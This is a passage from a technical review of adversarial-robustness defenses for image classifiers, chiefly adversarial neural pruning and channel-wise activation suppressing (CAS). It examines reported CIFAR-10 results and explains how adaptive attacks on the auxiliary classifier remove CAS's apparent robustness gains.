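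$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ J(\theta \odot M, x, y) + \lambda V \right]$$

The masks are trained on the adversarial loss, while the measured vulnerability enters the loss for the weights, so vulnerability does not directly determine which features are masked. The method can keep a feature that changes a lot under attack if removing it would make classification worse. This seems sensible, but it makes the method less of a filter for vulnerable features than its description suggests.

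Switching features fully on or off would leave no gradient for learning the masks, so Madaan and colleagues use a smooth substitute. Each mask entry has a learned probability $\pi_k$ of keeping its feature, and training samples

$$m_k = S\left( \frac{1}{\tau} \ln \frac{\pi_k\, u}{(1 - \pi_k)(1 - u)} \right)$$

where $S$ is the sigmoid function, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At low temperatures nearly all the samples are close to 0 or 1. A further penalty pulls the probabilities towards a prior that favours removing features, and its strength sets the trade-off between robustness and the size of the network.

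#### What the vulnerability formula leaves out

The formula measures how much a feature changes, whether or not the change matters for the label. In the earlier example of two invented features, the attack shifted each by 0.5, so both have the same vulnerability. Only one ended up supporting the wrong class, and only that one is non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

The measure also depends on scale. Suppose all the activations in one layer of a ReLU network are divided by ten and the next layer's incoming weights are multiplied by ten. The network computes the same function and is just as easy to attack, but the first layer's measured vulnerability falls by a factor of ten. A penalty on $V$ could reward this shrinkage, though weight decay, which penalises large weights, would counteract it somewhat.

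Madaan and colleagues report that their method is more robust than earlier defenses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while using a fraction of the full network's parameters. They also report higher clean accuracy on the CIFAR datasets than baseline adversarial training, which tends to reduce clean accuracy. Their network had the lowest average distortion of those they compared, but this is weak evidence for the conjecture about distortion because they had trained the network to minimise distortion.

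Removing features can reduce $V$ without any learning, because a feature fixed at zero cannot change under attack. But smaller networks are not necessarily more robust. Madaan and colleagues cite two studies that found sparser networks more robust when the sparsity was chosen well, and another that found the opposite.

Tramèr and colleagues did not include adversarial neural pruning among their thirteen defenses, so their results are not evidence for or against its reported robustness. Its design does avoid the faults that let attacks break SAP and k-WTA. The PGD attack used in training runs on the network with its masks applied, and Madaan and colleagues found that their method made the loss surface smoother, whereas k-WTA makes it jagged. The keep probabilities are also fixed after training, whereas in SAP and k-WTA the mask depends on the attacked image's activations, so a perturbation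 can change it. The result is essentially a smaller adversarially trained network, which standard attacks such as AutoAttack can test without adaptation.

Bai and colleagues criticise all four defenses for working on a layer's whole output without distinguishing its channels. This criticism fits SAP and k-WTA well, since both rank individual cells, but it fits adversarial neural pruning poorly, because its mask has one entry per channel in a convolutional layer. However, its probability of keeping each channel is the same for every image, even though a channel that helps to recognise ships may be useless or harmful for recognising cats. CAS instead learns separate channel weights for each class.

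## Channel-wise activation suppressing

Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) attaches a small linear classifier to a layer near the end of a network and rescales the layer's channels using the classifier's weights. Bai and colleagues designed it after comparing how clean and attacked images activate the channels of ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

### Larger and more uniform activations

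Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and averaged each of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer over its spatial positions. Without adversarial training, images attacked with PGD-20 generally produced larger averages than clean images. Adversarial training narrowed this gap by lowering the activations on attacked images, so they consider the problem of larger activations largely solved.

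Their second observation concerns how often each channel activates. For each class, they counted the images that activated each channel, treating a channel as active if its average activation exceeded 1% of the largest average among the 512 channels. They then sorted the channels by their counts on clean images and plotted the counts for attacked images in the same order.

In the ordinary ResNet-18, attacked images activated the channels more uniformly than clean images did. They often activated channels that clean images of the class rarely used and inhibited some of the most frequently used ones. Adversarial training brought the activation counts for clean and attacked images closer together, but attacked images still activated many of the rarely used channels, roughly those ranked 350 to 500. The general pattern was the same with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%. Bai and colleagues also found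 it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs.

They call the rarely used channels redundant and non-robust. This is looser than Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether a feature still correlates with the label under attack. A channel that activates for ships but not for airplanes is rarely used for airplanes, yet it is very useful for telling the two apart. How often a channel activates also doesn't show how easily an attacker can change it.

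The uniform activation may also be a result of misclassification rather than its cause. In ResNet-18, the final linear classifier takes the penultimate layer's channel averages as input. An attack that makes the network classify an airplane as a ship therefore has to change those averages, and will presumably raise some channels that ships normally activate. Because other airplanes are misclassified as birds or trucks, the attacked airplanes as a group would activate many channels that clean airplanes rarely use, whatever made the network vulnerable. Suppressing these channels could still help, but the uniform activation is not strong evidence that it would.

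### The module

For a layer with $K$ channels and $C$ classes, the auxiliary classifier has a $K \times C$ matrix of weights $M$, with one column per class. It takes the vector of spatial averages $\hat f$ and predicts class probabilities:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat f M)$$

The weight $M_{k,c}$ measures how strongly the auxiliary classifier treats channel $k$ as evidence for class $c$. CAS uses one column of these weights as the mask:

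$$\tilde f_k = \begin{cases} M_{k,y}\, f_k & \text{in training, where } y \text{ is the true class} \\ M_{k,\hat y}\, f_k & \text{at test time, where } \hat y \text{ is the auxiliary classifier's prediction} \end{cases}$$

An invented layer with three channels and two classes shows the calculation for an attacked picture of a cat.

| Channel | Average | Cat weight | Ship weight | Average × cat weight | Average × ship weight |
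|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Sum | | | | 1.83 | 1.54 |

The sums are the auxiliary classifier's scores for the two classes. The cat score is higher, so the module applies the cat weights and channel 3 shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09. If a slightly stronger attack raises channel 3 to 1.3, the scores become 1.87 for cat and 2.02 for ship, and the module applies the ship weights instead. Channel 1, the best evidence for a cat, then falls to 0.16, while channel 3 rises to 1.56. The mask therefore helps only if the auxiliary classifier is right, and otherwise does harm.

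The name "suppressing" is a little misleading, because the formula doesn't restrict the weights to between 0 and 1. A weight above 1 amplifies its channel, and a negative weight reverses the channel's sign.

Using the true class in training has a side effect that Bai and colleagues do not discuss: the mask leaks the label to the later layers. If every channel average equaled 1, the rescaled averages would be the column $M_y$, and the final layer could identify the class without any information from the image. Real activations vary, but the final layer could still lower its training loss by learning to recognize which column produced its input. At test time it would then tend to agree with the auxiliary classifier. Bai and colleagues do report that a module placed close to the output learns to make predictions very similar to the final layer's.

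#### Training with a joint loss

The network and the auxiliary classifiers learn together. With $S$ modules inserted, the loss on an attacked image $x'$ is

$$L(x', y) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x'), y\big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $p$ is the final prediction and $\hat p^{\,s}$ is the prediction of the $s$-th auxiliary classifier. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much the auxiliary predictions count. For each batch, training first runs PGD on this joint loss to find the perturbations. It then computes the auxiliary loss, rescales the channels with the true class's weights, computes the final loss, and updates all the parameters. With TRADES or MART, the auxiliary classifiers get their own version of that scheme's loss.

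Bai and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 20 on ResNet-18. Networks trained with larger values were generally more robust, especially against the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack.

The joint loss also matters to an attacker. At test time the module chooses one of $C$ columns, and no gradient passes through this discrete choice. The gradient of the final loss alone shows an attacker how the image affects the output under the current mask, but not how to make the module switch to another mask. The auxiliary loss provides a gradient for that. Bai and colleagues therefore ran their white-box attacks on the joint loss, which is a reasonable first attempt at an adaptive attack.

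### Ablations

An ablation tests whether the rescaling matters by training a ResNet-18 with the auxiliary classifier and its loss, but without multiplying the channels by the classifier's weights. All three networks in the table were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 84.27% | 60.46% | 46.50% | 48.97% |
| Auxiliary classifier, no rescaling | 83.42% | 59.81% | 44.20% | 46.27% |
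| Full CAS | 86.79% | 61.23% | 48.88% | 53.33% |

The auxiliary classifier by itself lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.3 points, and adding the rescaling raised it by 4.7, so the benefit doesn't come from the extra loss term. But the ablation doesn't establish that suppressing the intended channels helps, because the rescaling also passes the label to the later layers in training and adds a discrete choice that the attacker has to deal with. Removing the rescaling removes all three effects. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, object that Bai and colleagues never showed that CAS suppresses the channels it was meant to suppress.

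The evidence on that point is a set of plots in which attacked images activate fewer of the rarely used channels after CAS training. Networks trained with SAP and k-WTA showed little of this effect. These plots must be read carefully because the threshold for counting a channel as active depends on the largest channel. If the largest channel becomes ten times larger and the others stay the same, some of the others drop below 1% of its value and no longer count. Bai and colleagues therefore advise against comparing frequencies across networks, and compare clean with attacked images within each one.

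The module's position makes a large difference. ResNet-18 has four main blocks of layers, and CAS worked best after the last one.

| Position of the module | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | 71.89% | 49.69% | 40.26% | 46.46% |
| Block 3 | 83.05% | 59.20% | 47.84% | 48.19% |
| Block 4 | 86.79% | 61.23% | 48.88% | 53.33% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 83.77% | 58.32% | 48.27% | 54.62% |

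When placed after block 2, CAS did worse than plain adversarial training on every measure. When placed after block 3, it gained 1.3 points under PGD-20 but lost accuracy under FGSM and CW. Bai and colleagues suggest that channels in earlier layers correlate less with the class, so a linear classifier estimates their importance poorly. This is plausible, since later layers still have to combine those channels. It also means that CAS clearly works only where the auxiliary classifier does nearly the same job as the final one.

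### Reported gains

The next table gives ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint. Each cell shows accuracy without CAS and then with it.

| Training scheme | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.20 → 86.72% | 63.32 → 62.92% | 52.01 → 54.40% | 50.97 → 62.72% | 46.58 → 47.40% |
| TRADES | 82.68 → 84.75% | 63.15 → 63.94% | 53.05 → 57.20% | 50.46 → 67.77% | 48.28 → 48.40% |
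| MART | 78.90 → 85.99% | 63.29 → 64.23% | 54.92 → 58.21% | 50.31 → 69.91% | 47.06 → 48.45% |

The size of the improvement depends almost entirely on the attack. With MART, CAS added 19.6 points under CW, 3.3 under PGD-20 and 1.4 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, it added 17.3 points under CW but only 0.12 under AutoAttack, which would be 12 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The tables give one figure per network and no measure of variation between training runs, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

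At the last checkpoint, CAS raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.8 points with adversarial training and by 0.9 points with each of the other two schemes. The 2.8-point gain mostly reflects overfitting in the baseline, which fell from 46.58% at its best checkpoint to 41.90% at the last. CAS seems to slow that decline, but its 44.74% at the last checkpoint is still below what adversarial training without CAS reaches if stopped at its best checkpoint.

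Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD and CW, but conclude that the improvement is real and substantial and does not come from obfuscated gradients. "Substantial" is hard to defend for gains of 0.1 to 1.4 points. Standard AutoAttack also uses only the final output, so an attack that targets the auxiliary classifier might reduce these gains further.

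The rise in clean accuracy is more interesting, because a defense that misclassified fewer ordinary images at the same robustness would be useful. At the best checkpoint, CAS raised clean accuracy by 2.1 to 7.1 points with no loss under AutoAttack. It even raised the clean accuracy of a network with ordinary training from 92.75% to 94.56%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to better representations, with images of the same class closer together and different classes further apart.

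The CAS paper reported similar improvements under PGD-20 and CW in other settings. On SVHN, CAS raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's last-checkpoint accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.55% to 51.98%. With adversarial training on a wide 34-layer network, it raised best-checkpoint accuracy by 2.5 points under PGD-20 and 8.0 under CW.

On VGG16, CAS improved accuracy under PGD-20 by 7.0 points at the best checkpoint but only 0.7 at the last. It also raised clean accuracy from 70.32% to 82.25%, which suggests that the baseline was poorly trained and easy to improve on. The paper gives AutoAttack results only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether these other gains would survive AutoAttack, which removed most of the CW improvement.

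### Attacks that fail on CAS

If accuracy is much higher under CW than under AutoAttack, CW missed many adversarial examples. For MART, the difference is 21.5 points with CAS and 3.3 points without it, so with CAS, CW failed to find an adversarial example that existed for at least 21 in every 100 test images. The drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack was also larger with CAS under all three training schemes. It grew most for TRADES, from 4.8 to 8.8 points.

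The same table contains another warning sign. With CAS, the single-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy more than the iterative CW attack did for both TRADES (63.94% against 67.77%) and MART (64.23% against 69.91%). The two attacks use different losses here, so the comparison is not clean, but without CAS the CW attack was stronger by about 13 points in both cases.

The results under a black-box attack are the most extreme. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, describe an attack that searches for a distribution of perturbations instead of a single one. It draws random samples around a current mean, queries the network on each, and moves the mean towards the samples that brought the network closest to an error:

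$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \hat\ell_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the random noise in the $i$-th of $b$ samples, $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $\eta$ is the step size. The loss $\hat\ell_i$ is the right class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, standardised within each batch to mean zero and standard deviation one. Bai and colleagues call this attack NAttack, and it uses only the network's final output.

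They ran it on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 20,000 queries. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results with white-box PGD-20, both at the last checkpoint.

| Training scheme | PGD-20 without CAS | NAttack without CAS | PGD-20 with CAS | NAttack with CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.50% | 45.05% | 48.88% | 83.32% |
| TRADES | 52.80% | 49.25% | 55.99% | 79.42% |
| MART | 52.67% | 49.05% | 54.37% | 81.93% |

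Without CAS, NAttack was slightly stronger than PGD-20. With CAS, it almost stopped working, and the adversarially trained network correctly classified 83.32% of attacked images, compared with 86.79% of clean ones. The limit of 20,000 queries probably contributed, since it covers only about 67 rounds of 300 samples, while Li and colleagues allowed 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries. But the same limit applied to the networks without CAS, where NAttack succeeded.

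The difference is in the expected direction but suspiciously large. PGD-20 finds adversarial examples within the budget for about half of the images, and NAttack finds hardly any of them. The 38-point gain under NAttack therefore reflects how poorly NAttack works against CAS. *FACM* (2022) reports that its own defense is more robust than CAS under various attacks, except NAttack.

#### Do larger margins explain it?

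Bai and colleagues' explanation is that CAS enlarges the margin between the right class and the others. CW and NAttack both try to reduce this margin, so a larger margin should make these attacks less successful.

An increase in the scale of the margins can't be the reason. PGD on the CW loss uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so multiplying all the margins by ten would leave every step unchanged. NAttack standardises its losses, which has the same effect. The attacks also succeed as soon as the margin changes sign, and scaling doesn't affect the sign.

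CAS probably changed the shape of the loss so that reducing the final margin step by step no longer leads to an error. If margins had instead grown relative to the changes an attacker can cause within the budget, the robustness would be genuine and would hold against every attack, but AutoAttack found adversarial examples for more than half of the images.

The mask could do this because its weights depend on the auxiliary classifier's prediction. As long as that prediction is right, the weights favour the evidence for the correct class and the final margin stays large. When the prediction flips, the weights change abruptly and the margin may collapse. NAttack has no access to the auxiliary scores, so it has little information about how close the flip is. This resembles the jumps in k-WTA, although CAS has at most one choice per module, while k-WTA has many thousands.

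It doesn't fully explain the CW results, because those attacks used the joint loss and had access to the auxiliary scores. The reported benefit of a larger $\beta$ is also harder to interpret, because it was greatest under CW and some of it may come from the attack getting weaker as $\beta$ grows.

### The designers' own checks

Bai and colleagues knew that large margins could mislead an attack, and tested CAS against one designed for that problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Imbalanced Gradients* that the gradient of the margin has two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong class and one that lowers the right class. If the two point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even when following the smaller one would have succeeded.

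The Margin Decomposition attack first follows only one of the margin's two parts, alternating between them with each restart, and then switches to the full margin. Of 17 defenses tested, 6 did more than 2% worse against it than against the best previous single attack. Xingjun Ma worked on both this attack and CAS.

Against CAS, Bai and colleagues ran Margin Decomposition once on the auxiliary classifier's loss alone and once on the joint loss.

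| Training scheme | Without CAS | With CAS, auxiliary loss | With CAS, joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.35% | 46.27% | 49.56% |
| TRADES | 48.47% | 53.51% | 55.53% |
| MART | 46.99% | 49.89% | 55.75% |

They conclude that CAS is robust against the attack on the auxiliary loss, and every network with CAS did score higher than its baseline. But for TRADES and MART, this attack left accuracy at least 13 points below the CW results at both checkpoints, so much of the apparent robustness under CW was lost.

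The attack on the auxiliary loss alone was also 2.0 to 5.9 points stronger than the attack on the joint loss, so including the final prediction in the loss weakened the attack. Tramèr and colleagues warn about this danger of an inconsistent loss. All the main PGD-20 and CW results for CAS use the joint loss, so they probably overstate its robustness.

Under an ordinary PGD-20 attack on the auxiliary classifier alone, accuracy was 47.99% with adversarial training, 54.11% with TRADES and 54.48% with MART. Each figure is 1 to 2 points above the network without CAS, which Bai and colleagues take as evidence that the module is robust. The figures appear to be the auxiliary classifier's own accuracy, since the clean accuracy in the same test was 84.95% rather than the full network's 86.79%. If so, they don't show what happens to the final prediction after the auxiliary classifier has failed.

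Another check was to raise the perturbation budget. Under PGD-20, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network with CAS fell from 79.15% at a budget of 2/255 to 48.88% at 8/255, 16.64% at 16/255 and 2.48% at 32/255. The other two schemes behaved similarly. Bai and colleagues say this proves that the robustness doesn't come from obfuscated gradients.

The test shows that PGD on the joint loss still has a useful gradient to follow, but there was little reason to doubt the modest PGD-20 results. It would have been more informative with CW or NAttack, whose results were hard to believe.

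They also tried two attacks that had worked on SAP and k-WTA. CAS kept 56.47% accuracy under expectation over transformation and 53.20% under the averaged version of PGD, so both were weaker than plain PGD-20, which left 48.88%. CAS has no randomness to average over, which gave these attacks nothing to exploit. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 were weaker still and left 85.80%.

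Bai and colleagues attacked CAS using a joint loss with the same $\beta$ as in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose $\beta$ and found that when the attack targeted only the auxiliary classifier, the network with CAS was less robust than the same network without CAS. Bai and colleagues revised their paper in January 2022, after this result had appeared, but the abstract still claims that adding CAS to existing defenses makes them more robust.

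## Attacking the auxiliary classifier of CAS

Yan and colleagues trained their own CAS network and attacked it with PGD-20, varying how strongly the attack targeted the auxiliary classifiers and the final output. The network's accuracy ranged from 45.29% to 88.45%. The lowest figure is below the 46.62% that adversarial training achieved without CAS.

### The adaptive loss

Suppose a network has CAS modules in a set of layers $I$, with $|I|$ modules in total. Let $p$ be the final prediction and $p^l$ the auxiliary prediction at layer $l$. The attacker looks for a perturbation that maximises

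$$\ell_\beta(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p, y) + \frac{\beta}{(1+\beta)\,|I|} \sum_{l \in I} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p^l, y)$$

This is the joint loss from CAS training divided by $1+\beta$. The division has no effect on PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, but it keeps the loss finite as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta = 0$ the attacker ignores the auxiliary classifiers. At $\beta = 2$ they have twice the weight of the final prediction, whose weight goes to zero as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

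An attacker has no reason to use the $\beta$ that the designers chose for training, so Yan and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 10, 100 and infinity. At infinity, they attacked the auxiliary classifiers together and then one at a time. For each type of attack, they reported the lowest accuracy across these settings.

The reported minimum still somewhat favors the defense because it uses one setting for the whole test set. An attacker could try all nine settings on each image and succeed if any worked. Accuracy would then be no higher than that minimum, and probably a little lower.

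### Results for each target

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with PGD-10 as the training attack and a budget of 8/255. The results are for the last checkpoint. On unattacked images, the network had 84.56% accuracy without CAS and 86.73% with it.

| What the attack targets | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only ($\beta = 0$) | 83.17% | 88.45% | 88.52% | 88.24% |
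| $\beta = 0.1$ | 58.61% | 61.36% | 85.51% | 62.40% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 56.36% | 52.86% | 62.34% | 56.02% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 56.06% | 49.76% | 54.94% | 50.62% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 56.03% | 47.47% | 49.35% | 47.70% |
| $\beta = 100$ | 56.02% | 47.04% | 48.36% | 46.74% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 56.02% | 47.06% | 48.31% | 46.55% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 55.99% | 45.29% | 44.18% | 43.22% |
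| Second auxiliary classifier only | 82.68% | 87.87% | 87.79% | 87.72% |
| Network without CAS | 55.11% | 46.62% | 45.95% | 44.72% |

Attacking the final output with PGD-20 raised accuracy from 86.73% to 88.45%, so of the 10,000 test images, the attack must have corrected at least 172 that the network had originally misclassified. Accuracy was lower under the single-step FGSM attack than under 100 steps of PGD, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

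*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes similar results in other networks, which kept about 80–90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack although a better attack could break them completely. The CAS network does not break completely and keeps about 45% accuracy, probably because it has also had adversarial training.

Giving the auxiliary classifiers even a tenth of the final prediction's weight lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 27 points. It hardly affected accuracy under the CW attack, which was still 85.51%. PGD probably benefited because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes when the final prediction is very confident, which lets the small auxiliary term dominate. The margin in the CW loss doesn't saturate this way, so the final term continues to dominate.

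This also bears on the large CW gains that Bai and colleagues reported. At $\beta = 2$, CAS appeared to improve accuracy under CW by 9.0 points, but it reduced accuracy by 1.8 points when the attack targeted only the first auxiliary classifier. Because the gain disappears when the attacker changes the target, larger margins can't explain it.

Longer attacks on the joint loss were often weaker. For every $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10, PGD-100 left accuracy higher than PGD-20 did, although both used the same step size. This is further evidence that the joint loss is inconsistent, since more steps should increase the loss but did not cause more errors. The additional steps did help when the attack targeted the first auxiliary classifier, as they did on the network without CAS.

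CAS did worse than plain adversarial training only in that setting. In every other setting, it had higher accuracy under all four attacks. An evaluation that stopped after attacking both auxiliary classifiers together would have shown a gain for CAS of 0.4 points under PGD-20 and 1.8 under PGD-100. Tests of a defense with several modules should therefore include attacks on each module separately.

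FGSM was the only attack under which CAS kept a gain in the worst setting, at 0.9 points. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the iterative attacks found many more adversarial examples. By comparison, the choice of target changed the PGD-20 accuracy of Yan and colleagues' own defense, CIFS, by less than 4 points.

### How the mask hides the gradient

At test time, a rescaled channel is $\tilde f_k = M_{k,\hat y}\, f_k$, where $\hat y$ is the auxiliary classifier's predicted class. As the pixels change, the product rule gives

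$$\nabla_x \tilde f_k = M_{k,\hat y}\, \nabla_x f_k + f_k\, \nabla_x M_{k,\hat y}$$

The first term describes how the channel changes under the current mask, and the second describes how the mask itself changes. But $\hat y$ is a discrete choice, so for almost every image a tiny change to the pixels leaves $\hat y$ the same and the second term is zero. At the boundary between two classes, the mask jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. An attacker who follows the gradient of the final loss therefore can't tell from it how to change the mask, even though changing the mask may be the easiest way to cause an error.

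#### A two-channel example

In a simplified network with two channels, channel $a$ is evidence for a cat and channel $b$ is evidence for a ship. On a picture of a cat, $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.8$. The auxiliary classifier picks the class with the larger value, and the mask keeps that channel and sets the other to zero. The final classifier then picks the class with the larger masked value. The attacker can change each channel by at most 0.11.

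The mask keeps $a$ and removes $b$, so the final scores are 1.0 for cat and 0 for ship. The final margin is $a$. Its gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, so the attacker only lowers $a$, to 0.89. Since $a$ is still larger than 0.8, the mask stays the same and the attack fails.

An attacker who targets the auxiliary classifier reduces the margin $a - b$ by lowering $a$ to 0.89 and raising $b$ to 0.91. The auxiliary classifier now predicts ship, so the mask removes $a$, and the final scores are 0 for cat and 0.91 for ship.

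| Attack | $a$ | $b$ | Cat score | Ship score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | Cat |
| On the final margin | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 | Cat |
| On the auxiliary classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | Ship |
| On the same network without a mask | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | Ship |

For any pair of positive values, the masked and unmasked networks both predict the class with the larger value, so they have exactly the same adversarial examples. The mask changes only the gradient, which affects how often an attack on the final output succeeds.

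The mask also increases the margin from 0.2 to 1.0. As the attacker moves both channels towards the boundary, the unmasked margin shrinks steadily to zero, but the masked margin is still about 0.9 just before the boundary and drops to about −0.9 just after it. A small change in the channels can therefore cause an error even when the masked margin is large.

#### Negative weights

Zeroing the second channel explains why the attack makes too little progress, but not why it would raise accuracy above the clean level. The likely reason is that CAS weights can be negative. Suppose the mask for a cat multiplies $a$ by 1 and $b$ by −0.5, and the mask for a ship does the reverse. The auxiliary classifier's cat score then exceeds its ship score by $1.5(a - b)$, so it still chooses the class with the larger channel.

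On the same picture, the masked values are 1.0 and −0.4, and the final margin is $a + 0.5b$. To reduce this margin, an attacker lowers both channels, to 0.89 and 0.69. The difference between them is still 0.2, so the auxiliary classifier is no closer to changing its prediction. Because the mask has reversed the sign of $b$, the attacker has reduced the evidence for a ship while trying to increase the ship score.

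In a real network, the attacker changes pixels, and some channels respond to these changes more than others. If $b$ responds more strongly than $a$, this attack widens the gap and increases the auxiliary classifier's confidence that the picture shows a cat. The attack can also correct a mistake. If the auxiliary classifier has wrongly chosen the ship, the cat channel has a negative weight, so the attacker raises that channel to lower the final cat score. Once the cat channel exceeds the ship channel, the mask switches and the prediction becomes correct.

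This account is consistent with the 88.45% figure, but no published measurement of the weights confirms it. CIFS uses only non-negative multipliers, which rules out this reversal.

#### Why the second auxiliary classifier misleads the attacker

The attack on the second auxiliary classifier failed almost exactly as the attack on the final output did, leaving 87.87% accuracy under PGD-20. This is expected if "first" and "second" refer to the order of the modules in the network. The second module receives channels that the first mask has already rescaled, so its loss also treats that mask as fixed. Only the first auxiliary classifier uses activations that no mask has altered.

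The later predictions probably also depend heavily on the first one, because the masks leak the label to later layers during training. The attack results support this, since attacking only the classifier that makes the first prediction caused more final errors than any attack that included the final prediction.

An attacker could also make the hidden term visible. One way is to use backward pass differentiable approximation, replacing the mask in the backward pass with an average of all the columns, weighted by the auxiliary probabilities:

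$$\bar M_k = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \hat p_c\, M_{k,c}$$

This average changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so the final loss would include a gradient towards other masks. Using the average might work poorly when the auxiliary classifier is very confident, because the probabilities then barely change. Attacking the auxiliary loss directly is simpler and was enough to remove the gain.

### Other datasets and checkpoints

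The loss of robustness was not specific to the last checkpoint or to CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on SVHN and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For Fashion-MNIST, they used a smaller network and a perturbation budget of 0.3. The table gives accuracy under PGD-100.

| Dataset and checkpoint | Without CAS | With CAS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
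| CIFAR-10, last | 44.72% | 43.22% | −1.50 |
| CIFAR-10, best | 49.47% | 45.69% | −3.78 |
| SVHN, last | 45.81% | 43.75% | −2.06 |
| SVHN, best | 47.59% | 46.39% | −1.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, last | 60.99% | 59.51% | −1.48 |

On CIFAR-10, CAS slowed robust overfitting, as it had in the original tests. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points between the best and last checkpoints with CAS and by 4.8 points without it. But the best checkpoint with CAS was less accurate than the best one without it, so early stopping without CAS gave a better result. The differences in the table are small and come from one figure per network, so some may reflect variation between training runs, and their consistent direction is more informative than their exact size.

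AutoAttack gave similar results. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 42.70% accuracy with CAS and 44.00% without it. A wide 28-layer network had 46.55% and 47.20%, and the SVHN network had 39.30% and 40.60%. These tests used only two components of AutoAttack, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, and the CIFAR-10 tests used a sample of 2,000 images. The difference for the ResNet-18 is therefore only 26 images, and the difference for the wide network is 13, so neither would be convincing without the PGD results.

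AutoAttack's success is a little surprising, because in its standard form it attacks only the final output, where ordinary PGD failed. Its large early steps may carry some images across a boundary where the mask changes. The loss would then jump, and Auto-PGD would continue from the best point it had found. Another possible explanation is that Yan and colleagues gave AutoAttack the adaptive loss. They used the parameters from the official release but don't state which loss they used.

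CAS may make adversarial training slightly worse, and the perturbations used in training are a plausible cause. CAS training also attacks a joint loss with a fixed $\beta$, and the table of targets shows that such attacks miss many adversarial examples. At $\beta = 2$, accuracy was 4.5 points higher under PGD-20 than under the attack on the first auxiliary classifier. Weak training attacks had also reduced robustness in other defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

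### How reliable is the attack?

Yan and colleagues trained the CAS network themselves and were proposing a rival defense, so they had an incentive to find CAS weak and little reason to tune it carefully. The history of stochastic activation pruning shows that a reimplementation can differ from the original in ways that matter, even when the defense is in fact broken.

The available comparisons suggest that their CAS network was close to the original. Its clean accuracy was 86.73%, compared with the 86.79% Bai and colleagues had reported. The networks without CAS also had nearly identical accuracy under PGD-20, at 46.62% and 46.50%. At $\beta = 2$, the retrained CAS network had 49.76% accuracy, slightly more than the 48.88% in the original paper under its joint loss. A badly trained copy would probably have done worse in these tests too.

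The one visible difference is that the retrained network had two CAS modules, while most of the original ResNet-18 experiments used one, after the last of the network's four main blocks. If the two modules were in the last two of the eight smaller residual blocks, as they were for CIFS, both were within that last main block. The difference should not matter much, but nobody has shown the exact loss of accuracy for the original single-module design.

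When PGD-20 targeted only the auxiliary classifier, the original tests by Bai and colleagues showed a gain of 1.5 points from CAS, while the newer tests by Yan and colleagues showed a loss of 1.3. The original figure probably doesn't measure the final prediction, so the two may not be comparable. Differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap. Neither set of results supports the gains of 10 to 40 points that CAS had shown under CW and NAttack.

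Bai and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have independently repeated the attack on the auxiliary classifier. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), includes the same comparisons, so it isn't separate confirmation. Before publishing their own thirteen attacks, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of each defense and offered to share code or adversarial examples. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. A similar exchange about CAS would have helped settle whether the retrained network was a fair copy.

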